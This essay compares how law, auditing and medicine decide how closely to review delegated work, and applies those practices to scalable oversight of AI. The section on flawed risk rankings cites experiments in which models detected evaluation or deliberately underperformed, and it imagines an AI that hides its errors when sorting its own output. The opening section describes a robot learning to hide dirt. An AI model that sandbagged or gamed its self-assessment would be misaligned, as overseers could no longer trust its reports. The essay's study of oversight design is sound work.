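# How law, audit and medicine decide how closely to review delegated work, and what AI oversight can borrow

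## Delegation in three professions and the problem of overseeing AI

Delegated work is work that one person or system does while another person remains answerable for it. Law, auditing and medicine all depend on it. In a law firm, partners, who co-own the firm, give research and drafting to associates, who are employed lawyers, and to paralegals, who are not lawyers. In a company audit, an engagement partner is in charge, and junior staff do much of the testing of the accounts. In a teaching hospital, the attending physician is responsible for the patient but leaves much of the daily care to residents, who are doctors still training in a specialty, and to physician assistants, who are licensed clinicians but not doctors.

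Supervisors in law, audit and medicine cannot redo all the work they delegate, and there would be little point in delegating if they did. Each profession has therefore had to decide how much of the work to check, how deeply, and when. People who use AI systems now face the same decision, but with far more output per supervisor, and sometimes with output the supervisor could not have produced. Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI when its output is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided.

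### Who answers for the work

Most US states discipline their lawyers under versions of a national template, the Model Rules. One of these, the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1* (2019), requires partners to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the professional rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another lawyer must make the same efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows the rules. The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* covers help from people who are not lawyers. Under an ABA guideline on paralegals, which vLex reprints as *Provided the lawyer maintains responsibility for the work product*, a lawyer may delegate nearly any task to a paralegal, apart from those that law or professional rules reserve for lawyers, as long as the lawyer remains responsible for the work.

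The condition exists because the paralegal is not subject to professional discipline. The ethics rules do not bind nonlawyers, as the Minnesota State Bar Association's *Your ethical duty of supervision* (2019) points out, so the duty falls on the lawyers above them. According to a comment in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015), supervision should also take account of the assistants' lack of legal training. The duty also covers help from outside the firm. The ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3 in 2012 to stress this, according to guidelines on the South Carolina Bar's website. One of the examples in the Massachusetts comments is an internet service that stores client files.

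A supervising lawyer can be disciplined for careless supervision but does not guarantee every result. According to the comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of a Partner or Supervisory Lawyer*, a supervisor shares the blame for a subordinate's violation if they ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A supervisor who knew nothing of the violation may still have breached the separate duty to supervise. Other law determines whether a client can sue.

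Auditing is stricter. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 1201* makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit and its performance, and so for the supervision of everyone on the team, including people from other firms. The partner may get senior staff to supervise junior staff, but their help "does not replace or reduce the engagement partner's responsibility". Before the report goes out, the partner must personally review enough of the file to determine, among other things, that the team carried out the audit as planned, dealt properly with the significant judgments and has evidence for its conclusions. How much more supervision is needed depends on the company, the task, the risk of misstatement and the skill of the person doing the work. In audits with several tiers, where one outside auditor helps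 to supervise another, the lead auditor must evaluate that supervision.

In medicine, the duty is owed to a particular patient. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets requirements for US residency programs in *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026). The attending physician is "ultimately responsible" for the patient's care, but every physician shares responsibility for their own efforts. Each patient must have an identifiable, accountable attending, and residents and faculty must tell patients what part each of them plays. These requirements cover residents; state law governs how physician assistants work with physicians.

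So people who delegate work remain responsible for it, though in most of these cases the worker takes on some responsibility too. An associate has a personal duty to obey the professional rules, and audit staff must speak up when they disagree about something significant. The paralegal is the exception, at least for professional discipline, and an AI system is closer to the paralegal than to the associate or the resident. No bar or medical board can discipline an AI system, so the person who uses its work is the only one who answers for that work.

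Professionals remain responsible for work they delegate, but this responsibility does not determine how much of it they should check. A lawyer might satisfy "reasonable efforts" by reading every page of one person's work and a tenth of another's.

### Too much to check, or too hard to judge

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. Its designers want it to do whatever would please a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result, but they can't inspect every training run that closely. They rely instead on signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may then learn to hide the dirt. The paper treats this as a problem of using a limited "oversight budget" well.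 One experiment it proposes is to show a learning system its reward on a random 10% of episodes, while still judging it on all of them, to test whether it can learn nearly as fast as with full feedback.

In that account the human judge is competent but short of time. Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, in which case more time may not help. Its "sandwiching" experiments therefore used people who lacked the expertise to check a model's answers unaided. Later definitions mostly follow this one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, refers to tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, the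 cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

A lack of time and a lack of understanding call for different remedies. Reviewers who are short of time can choose better what to read, and professions have long experience of making those choices. If reviewers do not understand the work, a different reviewer or a different kind of evidence is needed.

Review also serves different purposes in the research and in the professions. Amodei and colleagues wanted feedback to train the system to do better work. A partner reading a draft contract mostly wants to find the mistakes in that contract before the client signs it. Supervisors of AI need review for both purposes, and a method that serves one may do little for the other.

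Software development offers the best-documented case of delegation producing more work than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer had asked them, in June 2025, to double their output with AI within a year. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they join the shared code. By April 2026 the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Over the same period,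 the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat or declined slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that reverts miss many defects. The study also covers only one company, which has unlimited budgets for AI tools.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source code from 224 organizations with prominent AI projects. Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to less than half the early-2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% of that rate on changes with detectable AI use. Among accounts that submit changes in bulk, human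 review covered fewer than 30% of pull requests. Comments are only a proxy for attention, since a longer change does not always need more of them, but it looks as though reviewers can cover the same share of changes while reading them less closely.

The volume of code is still rising. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub, the main host for the world's software, received roughly one billion code submissions in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

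Clear examples of output that the reviewer cannot judge are harder to find. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, has several candidates. The most striking number comes from a test in which a model must make a small training program run faster. By April 2026 Claude had made the program about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. People can judge this work quite easily even though they could not produce it, by timing the program and running a fixed set of correctness tests.

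Anthropic found, looking back, that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Expert engineers had written that code and missed those bugs. Some of them may have lacked time rather than skill, so the finding does not isolate lack of skill as the cause, but a careful expert's approval is still weaker evidence than it looks. One employee describes days when everything breaks and "I don't understand why", and a person in that position can read the code but cannot usefully review it.

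Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. That seems right for routine code, but the first problem contributes to the second. Reviewers who stop reading because there is too much output may find some months later that they can no longer understand it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help had a weaker grasp of the concepts and weaker debugging skills.

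### The errors that review leaves behind

A small formula makes it possible to compare ways of reviewing. Suppose a worker, human or machine, produces N items, and a share e of them contain an error. A reviewer picks a share c of the items at random and notices a share s of the errors in them, which is the reviewer's catch rate. If someone corrects every error the reviewer notices, the expected number of errors left is

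N × e × (1 − c × s)

Take 10,000 items with an error rate of 2%, of which the reviewer checks 10% with a catch rate of 70%. The pile contains 200 errors. About 20 of them fall among the 1,000 items under review, the reviewer catches 14, and 186 remain. Changing one or two terms at a time gives a feel for which of them matter:

| Change from the base case | Errors made | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
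| None | 200 | 14 | 186 |
| Catch rate rises to 100% | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Share reviewed doubles to 20% | 200 | 28 | 172 |
| Error rate halves to 1% | 100 | 7 | 93 |
| Reviewer checks every item | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Reviewer checks every item, but catch rate falls to 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 |

A perfect reviewer who checks a random tenth of the work catches only about a tenth of the errors, so a better worker reduces the total far more. Random review of a small share is much better for estimating how many errors the work contains than for removing them.

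Of the two difficulties of scalable oversight, too much output lowers c, and output beyond the reviewer's understanding lowers s. The last row of the table shows that a reviewer who reads all 10,000 items but catches one error in ten leaves as many errors behind as a perfect reviewer who reads 1,000. A low s is also easy to miss, because supervisors know how many items they checked but can't know the catch rate without someone who can tell which errors got through.

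The formula can be applied to the figures from He and colleagues if we assume that the error rate at that company stayed the same and that human reviewers still caught 70% of the errors in the changes they reviewed. With 3.1 times the volume and coverage down from 89% to 68%, the number of errors left after human review would have grown about 4.3 times. If reverts tracked those errors, the share of changes reverted should have risen by nearly 40%, but it did not rise. The AI-written code may have contained fewer errors, the automated reviewers may have caught errors in changes that people no longer reviewed, or reverts may be too coarse a measure. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

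The formula counts a misplaced comma and a fatal drug dose as one error each, assumes that the reviewer is equally good on every item, and leaves out time. The professions make up for much of this through their choices about review, and five of those choices matter most.

The first decision is which items to check. If a supervisor can identify a riskier tenth of the work that holds half of the errors, the same 1,000 reviews at the same catch rate find 70 errors, compared with 14 under random selection. In the formula, the share of errors that fall into the reviewed pile then replaces c. Supervisors also decide which worker gets a task and how closely to watch that worker, which affects e. The number of items they check sets c directly. When they check matters because an error found before the work takes effect needs only a correction, while the same error found a month later may already have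 lost the client the case. They also choose the reviewer, which matters because a tax lawyer will notice things in a tax opinion that an equally diligent litigator would miss.

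## Grading the work by what an error would cost

A supervisor can decide how closely to review a task before anyone has started on it, by estimating how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Auditors have gone furthest in turning that estimate into a procedure. The PCAOB's AS 1201 lists four things that an engagement partner should take into account when deciding how much supervision the staff need:

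- the nature of the company, including its size and complexity
- the nature of each person's work, meaning the procedures they will perform and the controls, accounts or disclosures they will test
- the risks of material misstatement, which are roughly the chances that the accounts contain an error big enough to matter
- the knowledge, skill and ability of each person

Every item except the worker's skill describes the work itself, and the partner can assess those items without seeing any output. A note to the list adds that the extent of supervision should be "commensurate with the risks of material misstatement". A partner who divided review time evenly across the file would therefore break the rule, unless every part was equally risky.

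Higher risk can also change what the supervisor does. When an outside firm audits part of a company, it normally describes its planned procedures for the lead auditor to review. As the need for supervision grows, the lead auditor may have to choose the procedures instead. The PCAOB's *AS 2101*, on planning, applies the same principle to companies with many sites. The auditor assesses the risk at each site and gives it a matching level of attention. Signs of risk include unusual transactions and local managers who cannot effectively supervise the people they have delegated authority to.

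### Materiality and the audit risk model

The formula for errors left after review gives every error the same weight. Auditors avoid this by setting a threshold, called materiality, above which an error would matter to those who rely on the work. If an auditor sets materiality at $1 million for a manufacturer, an inventory count that could be wrong by $5 million needs careful testing, but a few hundred dollars of missing stationery does not. The auditor makes a preliminary judgment of materiality while planning. A lead auditor also tells any outside firm how much misstatement is tolerable in its part of the accounts. If the lead auditor has set an amount below which errors are too trivial to tally, it tells the firm that amount too.

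Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. The standard model breaks it into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

An O'Reilly guide to the standards defines inherent risk as how prone an item is to material misstatement before considering the company's safeguards. Control risk is the chance that those safeguards, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* explains that the risk of material misstatement is the product of inherent risk and control risk. The auditor can assess that risk but can change only detection risk, by testing more, testing better, or testing at a different time.

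Take an auditor who will accept an audit risk of 5% and who cautiously puts inherent risk at 100%. If the company's controls would stop half of all material misstatements, control risk is 50%, and the highest acceptable detection risk is

0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10, or 10%

If the auditor cannot rely on the controls at all, control risk is 100%, and detection risk may be only

0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 1.00) = 0.05, or 5%

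Good controls therefore let the auditor do less, but only if they are as good as the auditor believes. If the auditor plans for a 10% detection risk and the controls turn out to be useless, audit risk is 10%, twice what the auditor intended. If the auditor had put control risk at 20%, and so planned for a 25% detection risk, audit risk would be 25%. This is a good reason for the rule in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 8*, an earlier numbering of its audit risk standard, that auditors who want to rely on controls must have evidence from testing them. Automated tests on AI-written code are also controls. A supervisor who reads less of the code because the tests exist should find out what share of bugs they catch, perhaps by planting some.

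In this model, review alone can lower risk only so far. For a single error, detection risk is 1 − c × s, where c is the share of items reviewed and s is the reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer with a catch rate of 70% who reads everything still has a detection risk of 30%, which misses both targets above. That reviewer needs a second reviewer, or controls that stop about five errors in six. Auditors often have an easier job than this suggests, because a material misstatement may be spread over many entries, and finding one of them can be enough to reveal it.

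Auditors rarely use the model as a calculation and mostly treat it as a guide to judgment. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* calls for a lower detection risk when the risk of misstatement is higher, and for audit risk to be "appropriately low", without fixing a percentage. A figure like 50% for control risk is an opinion, because nobody has audited the same company enough times to count the failures. Multiplying the estimates is also misleading when one cause raises several of the risks together. For example, a finance director who invents sales can override the company's controls and forge the documents that the auditor will ask to see. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the US securities regulator, warns auditors against risk assessments that concentrate on error and overlook fraud. Under AS 2101, the auditor must also change the audit plan if a revised risk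 assessment requires it.

### Tasks that the law reserves

Law also grades supervision by risk, but for some tasks it sets a fixed rule instead. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six kinds of legal activity, including probate work and the conduct of litigation, for people whom the Act authorises or exempts. Anyone else who carries on one of them commits a crime. Lawyers can apply such a rule without estimating risk, but they have to know what it prohibits, and in 2025 it became clear that many did not.

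The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys sued Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, who objected to a Mr Middleton's role in the claim. Middleton was not an authorised lawyer, but a solicitor supervised him, speaking to him regularly about individual cases and meeting him in person each month. In September 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised staff may support a solicitor who is conducting litigation but may not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates them, had both argued for that distinction. The ruling was awkward for the profession because firms commonly let experienced clerks start simple debt and injury claims.

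In the appeal, *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), the Law Society first argued that a solicitor must approve the documents before a clerk starts any proceedings, even if the deadline is about to pass and nobody can reach the solicitor. It then accepted an exception, proposed by the SRA, for simple claims under rigorous systems. On March 31, 2026, the Court of Appeal rejected the High Court's distinction and held that an unauthorised person may perform any task within the conduct of litigation on behalf of an authorised individual, as long as that individual keeps the responsibility and supervises properly. Some work will need approval in advance, but for routine work, regular meetings and checks on a sample of files may be enough.

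So the court replaced most of the fixed rule with a judgement of degree, but some fixed limits remain. People who represent themselves in court still cannot hand the conduct of their case to an unauthorised helper. Lady Justice Andrews added that a worker who is not really acting on the authorised lawyer's behalf still commits an offence. Putting a solicitor's name on the file would not satisfy that test if the solicitor had no control over the case.

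The reserved list is also a poor guide to how much harm an error would do. In a 2017 paper that Nelson quotes in the *New Law Journal*, Stephen Mayson called the six reserved activities "historical anachronisms" that often resulted from political bargaining. The Court of Appeal's examples support this criticism. Issuing a claim form counts as conducting litigation, but giving legal advice about the case, gathering evidence and writing to the other side probably do not. Bad advice to sue could easily cost a client more than a badly completed form.

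The SRA's *Effective supervision*, which the regulator rewrote after the appeal, focuses much more on harm. Firms are asked to consider whether a mistake could lead to imprisonment or deportation, whether the client would have much chance of redress, how vulnerable the client is and how much judgment the work requires. However, a graded scale takes more explaining than a single dividing line, and the guidance grew from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. A scale also leaves more room for a busy supervisor to decide that a task is probably routine.

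### A trial of risk-ranked reading

Medicine has the best experimental evidence on ranking work before people review it. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although only a few women in every thousand have cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the main screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

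In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which turned out to be 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were told to display only at the end of their own reading.

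A screening method that finds more cancers is not necessarily better, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, those that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported those results a year later.

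| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

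Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 0.88 times the rate under standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they did. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

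Taking a second reader away from more than nine examinations in ten saves work, but it cannot by itself find more cancers. The extra detections must have come from another part of the system, such as the marks on the images or the radiologists' knowledge of the score. Hernström and colleagues hoped that high scores would make readers more alert and low scores would make them less prone to false alarms, but the trial can't separate these effects. A hospital or software company that copied only the ranking should expect to save time but not to catch more problems.

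At every level of risk, each examination also had at least one human reader who could overrule the program. The program flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were supposed to recall all the women in this group except for obvious false alarms, and they recalled 38.9%.

An older retrospective study, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, suggests what could happen without that minimum. If radiologists had skipped every examination with a score of 5 or below, they would have left about half of the examinations unread and missed seven cancers, or 10.3% of the total. A panel of radiologists judged six of the seven to be clearly visible. If they had skipped only examinations with scores of 1 and 2, radiologists would have missed no cancers. The numbers are small, but they support reading low-risk work lightly rather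 than skipping it.

### Likely errors and costly errors

When a reviewer picks items by risk, the errors-left formula needs the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed pile, h, in place of the share of items reviewed. The expected number left is then

N × e × (1 − h × s)

In the earlier example of 10,000 items, 200 errors and a 70% catch rate, h rises from 10% to 50% if the riskiest tenth holds half the errors. The reviewer then catches 70 errors instead of 14 and leaves 130 uncaught. To catch 70 by random selection, the reviewer would have to read half the items.

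This still counts every error equally. Suppose that 10 of the 200 errors are serious and do 100 units of harm each, while the other 190 do 1 unit each, for a total of 1,190. Suppose also that the tenth of items most likely to contain an error holds 95 of the minor errors but only one of the serious ones, because workers take more care over important items. The tenth with the highest stakes holds all 10 serious errors and 9 minor ones.

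| Which 1,000 items the reviewer reads | Errors caught | Cost avoided |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 14 | 83 |
| Those most likely to contain an error | 67 | 137 |
| Those where an error would cost most | 13 | 706 |

Reviewing the high-stakes items catches fewer errors than reviewing a random selection, but it prevents more than eight times as much loss. The numbers are invented, and the stakes in real work are rarely so easy to see in advance, but the example shows why a supervisor should be wary of judging a review system by the number of errors it finds. The MASAI score ranks mammograms by the likelihood of cancer, which works because the stakes are always the same, a possible cancer. Auditors consider both the size of an error, through materiality, and its likelihood, through inherent and control risk.

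### What makes an AI task risky

A hospital reviewing a mammogram knows what kind of error it fears, but a supervisor of a general-purpose AI system may have to compare how serious an error would be in tasks as different as drafting an email and migrating a database. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, describes eleven characteristics of a task that can help with this comparison. Three seem most useful for ranking tasks: criticality (how bad the consequences of failure would be), reversibility and verifiability. The paper proposes its framework without testing it experimentally, so it can suggest what to look at but not how much weight each characteristic deserves.

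Reversibility is probably the easiest criterion to apply. A person can undo an AI system's work when it drafts an email or flags a database entry, but may not be able to when it sends the email, deletes the database or executes a trade. Supervisors can usually tell which kind of action a task involves without understanding its content, and they can use software permissions to make the system ask before doing anything that may be irreversible.

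A ranking should also consider reach, meaning how many people or systems one error affects. Tomašev and colleagues do not list it separately. In a fictional case from the SRA's guidance, six paralegals at a conveyancing firm used one template to advise clients on leases from a housing developer. The developer changed its standard terms, and nobody updated the template. The supervising partner looked only at questions the paralegals brought to her, so the mistake lasted for more than five years. Each letter was routine, low-risk work, but an error in the template could affect all of them. AI systems make this pattern common, because thousands of outputs may depend on one set of instructions. It makes sense to rank those instructions much higher than any single output.

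Checkability is harder to use because it can justify either more review or less. Errors in hard-to-check work are more likely to survive, so that work needs more oversight. But an hour of review also catches fewer errors there, so a reviewer who wants to catch as many as possible would spend it on easier material. Tomašev and colleagues would avoid the problem by splitting a task until a proof, an automated test or some other precise method can verify each piece. That should work well for much software but less well for a contract, where clauses can each be correct and still contradict one another, so someone also has to check the whole.

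More review doesn't help much with tasks that nobody can undo or properly check. For these, a fixed rule against delegation, like those in law, seems better than graded levels of review. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, for example, excludes some drugs. A supervisor can rank the remaining tasks by the likely harm from an error and revisit the ranking when the system or its uses change.

For tasks at the bottom of the list, formal oversight may take more effort than it saves. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that short, predictable tasks with little at stake could be exempt from the delegation procedures they propose. The lease template shows why it is worth checking how far an error could spread before putting a task in that group.

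### When the ranking is wrong

A supervisor can mistake a bad risk ranking for an improvement in the work. Suppose the supervisor expects the riskiest tenth to hold half of the 200 errors, and so expects the reviewer to find 70. If the ranking is no better than chance, the reviewer will find only 14. The supervisor may then conclude that the worker has improved, and cut back on review.

Even a well-tested ranking can be weak on the errors that matter most, those that reviewers miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a retrospective study of Norwegian data, examined the version of Transpara used in MASAI. The program gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected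 cancers, but its result for interval cancers was almost unchanged, at 44.5%. Some interval cancers are not visible at screening, and putting 45% of them in roughly the top tenth is far better than chance. But a supervisor who tests a ranking only on errors that reviewers already catch will overestimate how well it works.

Mammograms do not react to being ranked, but an AI system might when it ranks its own work, for instance by reporting how confident it is in each answer. The most ordinary problem is overconfidence. Current models tend to be too sure of wrong answers, as Tomašev and colleagues note, so some of the worst errors may be labelled low-risk. The same paper cites controlled experiments in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed. A system that behaved like this while sorting its own output could do worse than random selection.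 If it put only 2% of its errors in the pile for review, the reviewer would catch about 3 of the 200 errors, compared with 14 from reviewing a random tenth of the work.

It is safer to rank work by facts that the system does not supply, such as whether an action spends money or how many customers it affects. Supervisors also need to look at some of the work that ranks too low to require review. For example, the SRA says that when a supervisor sees only a small sample of low-risk work, the sample should include work that the supervised person has not asked the supervisor to look at.

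Suppose the supervisor in the example moves 200 of the 1,000 reviews to random items from the lower-ranked 9,000. If the ranking works as expected, the reviewer now catches about 58 errors, down from 70. In return, the supervisor can work out why the high-risk pile contains fewer errors than expected. If the ranking has failed, the reviewer should find about three errors in the 200 random items. If the worker has improved and the ranking still works, the reviewer will most likely find none. Three is a small number, so one round may not be enough to tell these explanations apart, but a few rounds should be.

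## Grading the worker by tested competence

Hospitals watch a first-year resident perform a caesarean section far more closely than they watch an experienced surgeon, even though the stakes are much the same. Auditors also adjust how closely they review work to each staff member's knowledge, skill and ability. Medical training has the most developed system for deciding how far to trust a particular worker with a particular task.

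### Entrustable professional activities

In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed dividing doctors' work into entrustable professional activities, or EPAs. An EPA is a unit of work that a hospital can hand over completely to a trainee who has shown they can do it unsupervised. Entrustment is the decision to let someone do a specified task under a specified level of supervision.

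In *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, ten Cate and Taylor count an activity as an entrustable professional activity (EPA) only if it has a clear beginning and end, people can observe it and measure the result, and it contributes to patients' care. Organizing birthday gifts for the secretaries is not an EPA because it is not part of patients' care. A student nurse performs a very small EPA by taking a temperature and recording it without anyone double-checking. A medical student who ranks possible diagnoses does not perform one if a supervisor will always review the ranking, because a real contribution "does not have to be checked again". By that test, people who recheck all of an AI system's output have not yet entrusted it with anything.

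The full description of an EPA has eight parts, including the limits of the activity, the harm that could follow if it goes wrong, the evidence a trainee needs before entrustment, and how long entrustment lasts if the trainee stops practicing.

Entrustment has five main levels, which ten Cate and Taylor illustrate with the record of a "trainee Jones" over four years of residency. They don't name Jones's activities, so suppose the first is performing caesarean sections.

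| Level | What the trainee may do | When Jones is at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | First half of year 1 |
| 2 | Operate with a supervisor in the room | Second half of year 1 to end of year 2 |
| 3 | Operate with a supervisor quickly available | First half of year 3 |
| 4 | Operate unsupervised | Second half of year 3 to first half of year 4 |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | Second half of year 4 |

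The biggest change is from level 2 to level 3, when the supervisor waits down the corridor instead of in the room. The supervisor can no longer see trouble and step in, so the hospital depends on Jones to recognize it and call.

Jones progresses at a different speed in each activity. In the first half of year 3, Jones already supervises juniors in one activity but still needs a supervisor in the room for another. An overall grade would not show either fact.

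The ACGME uses three broader levels of supervision for US residents. Under direct supervision, the supervisor is present or watches remotely. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is elsewhere but available to help. Under oversight, the supervisor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback.

Supervisors make most entrustment decisions on the spot. A doctor on a night shift might ask a trainee to assess and admit a patient, and agree to review the case in the morning if the patient is stable. This ad hoc decision covers only that patient on that night. A committee usually makes the formal decisions, which educators call summative, and these allow the trainee to see all such patients alone from then on.

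The committee should draw on several kinds of evidence, such as direct observation, discussions of cases, feedback from colleagues and the patient records Jones has written. For most smaller activities, the medical school in Utrecht requires two recent satisfactory observations and two satisfactory discussions. In the discussions, a supervisor asks what the student would do about an unusual patient or a complication. The counts are meant as guidelines, and ten Cate and Taylor have seen programs make worse decisions by calculating competence from them.

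Trust can also go down. A resident allowed to manage complex deliveries unsupervised at a general hospital may need a supervisor in the room, or close by, after moving to a referral center where every patient is complex. Entrustment can also lapse without practice, after weeks for some activities and years for others.

### How well supervisors judge readiness

Rules that require a fixed amount of experience can be badly wrong. Spier and colleagues, whom ten Cate and Taylor cite, studied doctors learning to perform colonoscopies. The usual rule was that a doctor could work independently after 140 supervised procedures, but it took 500 before every doctor in the study succeeded 90% of the time. The slowest learner determines the 500 figure, so most of the doctors probably needed fewer. A hospital that applied the 140-procedure rule would still have let some of them work independently too early.

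Expert judgment can also be inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on chat-based exams that use AI, gathers some of the evidence. In the clinical exams for the MRCP, a British qualification for physicians, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. At five medical schools, pairs of examiners who scored the same performances agreed poorly. However, a supervisor who works with a resident for months has much more evidence to judge from than these examiners had.

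*Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018) surveyed 54 directors of Dutch obstetrics and gynecology programs and interviewed 12 faculty members. The programs had been formally entrusting residents with 74 activities for about a decade. All but one of the directors liked the system, yet 32 of the 54 did not agree that a resident who had earned entrustment in every activity was a competent gynecologist. Some of them thought that the decisions neglected communication and collaboration. When asked to choose the three most important factors in an entrustment decision, 81% of directors picked their colleagues' experience with the resident, and only 19% picked performance on nontechnical skills.

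Faculty members tended to prefer their own judgment on the day because they could take it back, whereas formal entrustment felt permanent. One described colleagues who look at a resident with the right paperwork and think, "I do not trust this resident to be completely responsible for my patient." The researchers did not test whether these informal judgments predicted performance better than the record did. But supervisors will work around a formal status that they find hard to withdraw, which is a reason to make trust in an AI system easy to reduce.

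### The ABA's advice on checking AI output

Lawyers have a version of entrustment for software. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association advises that how much a lawyer must check depends on the AI tool and the task. A tool designed for legal practice, or for one discrete task, may need less review, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with it provides "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". In the ABA's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts tests the tool on a smaller set first. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not need to check the rest by hand.

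People who check delegated work less closely are still just as responsible for it. *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*, in Colorado Lawyer, explains that Colorado added a sentence to its professional rules in 2026 to make this explicit for AI: technology's growing role "does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities".

National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) sharply criticizes the ABA's reasoning, arguing that earlier experience should never reduce the checking of citations, quotations or case analysis. It points out that the ABA itself calls generative AI "a rapidly moving target", and that its opinion cites a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools produced false material 17% to 33% of the time.

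The critic is right about citations, whatever the tool's record. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and citing one that does not exist can lead to sanctions. Contract summaries are different, because checking one properly means reading the contract, which is the work the lawyer wanted to avoid. If experience with the tool counts for nothing in reviewing summaries, the tool is of little use. The ABA's approach can work for summaries, but only if the smaller set of contracts resembles the rest and the tool stays the same.

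Suppose a lawyer has 1,000 contracts to summarize. Of these, 800 follow a standard form, and 200 are poor scans or have heavy amendments. The tool gets 1% of the standard contracts wrong and 15% of the difficult ones, so the lawyer should expect about 8 + 30 = 38 faulty summaries. The chance that a test of 50 contracts turns up no errors at all depends on which ones the lawyer picks:

| Contracts in the test | Chance of finding no errors |
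|---|---|
| The first 50 in the folder, all standard | 61% |
| 50 at random from the whole set | 14% |
| 25 standard and 25 difficult | 1% |

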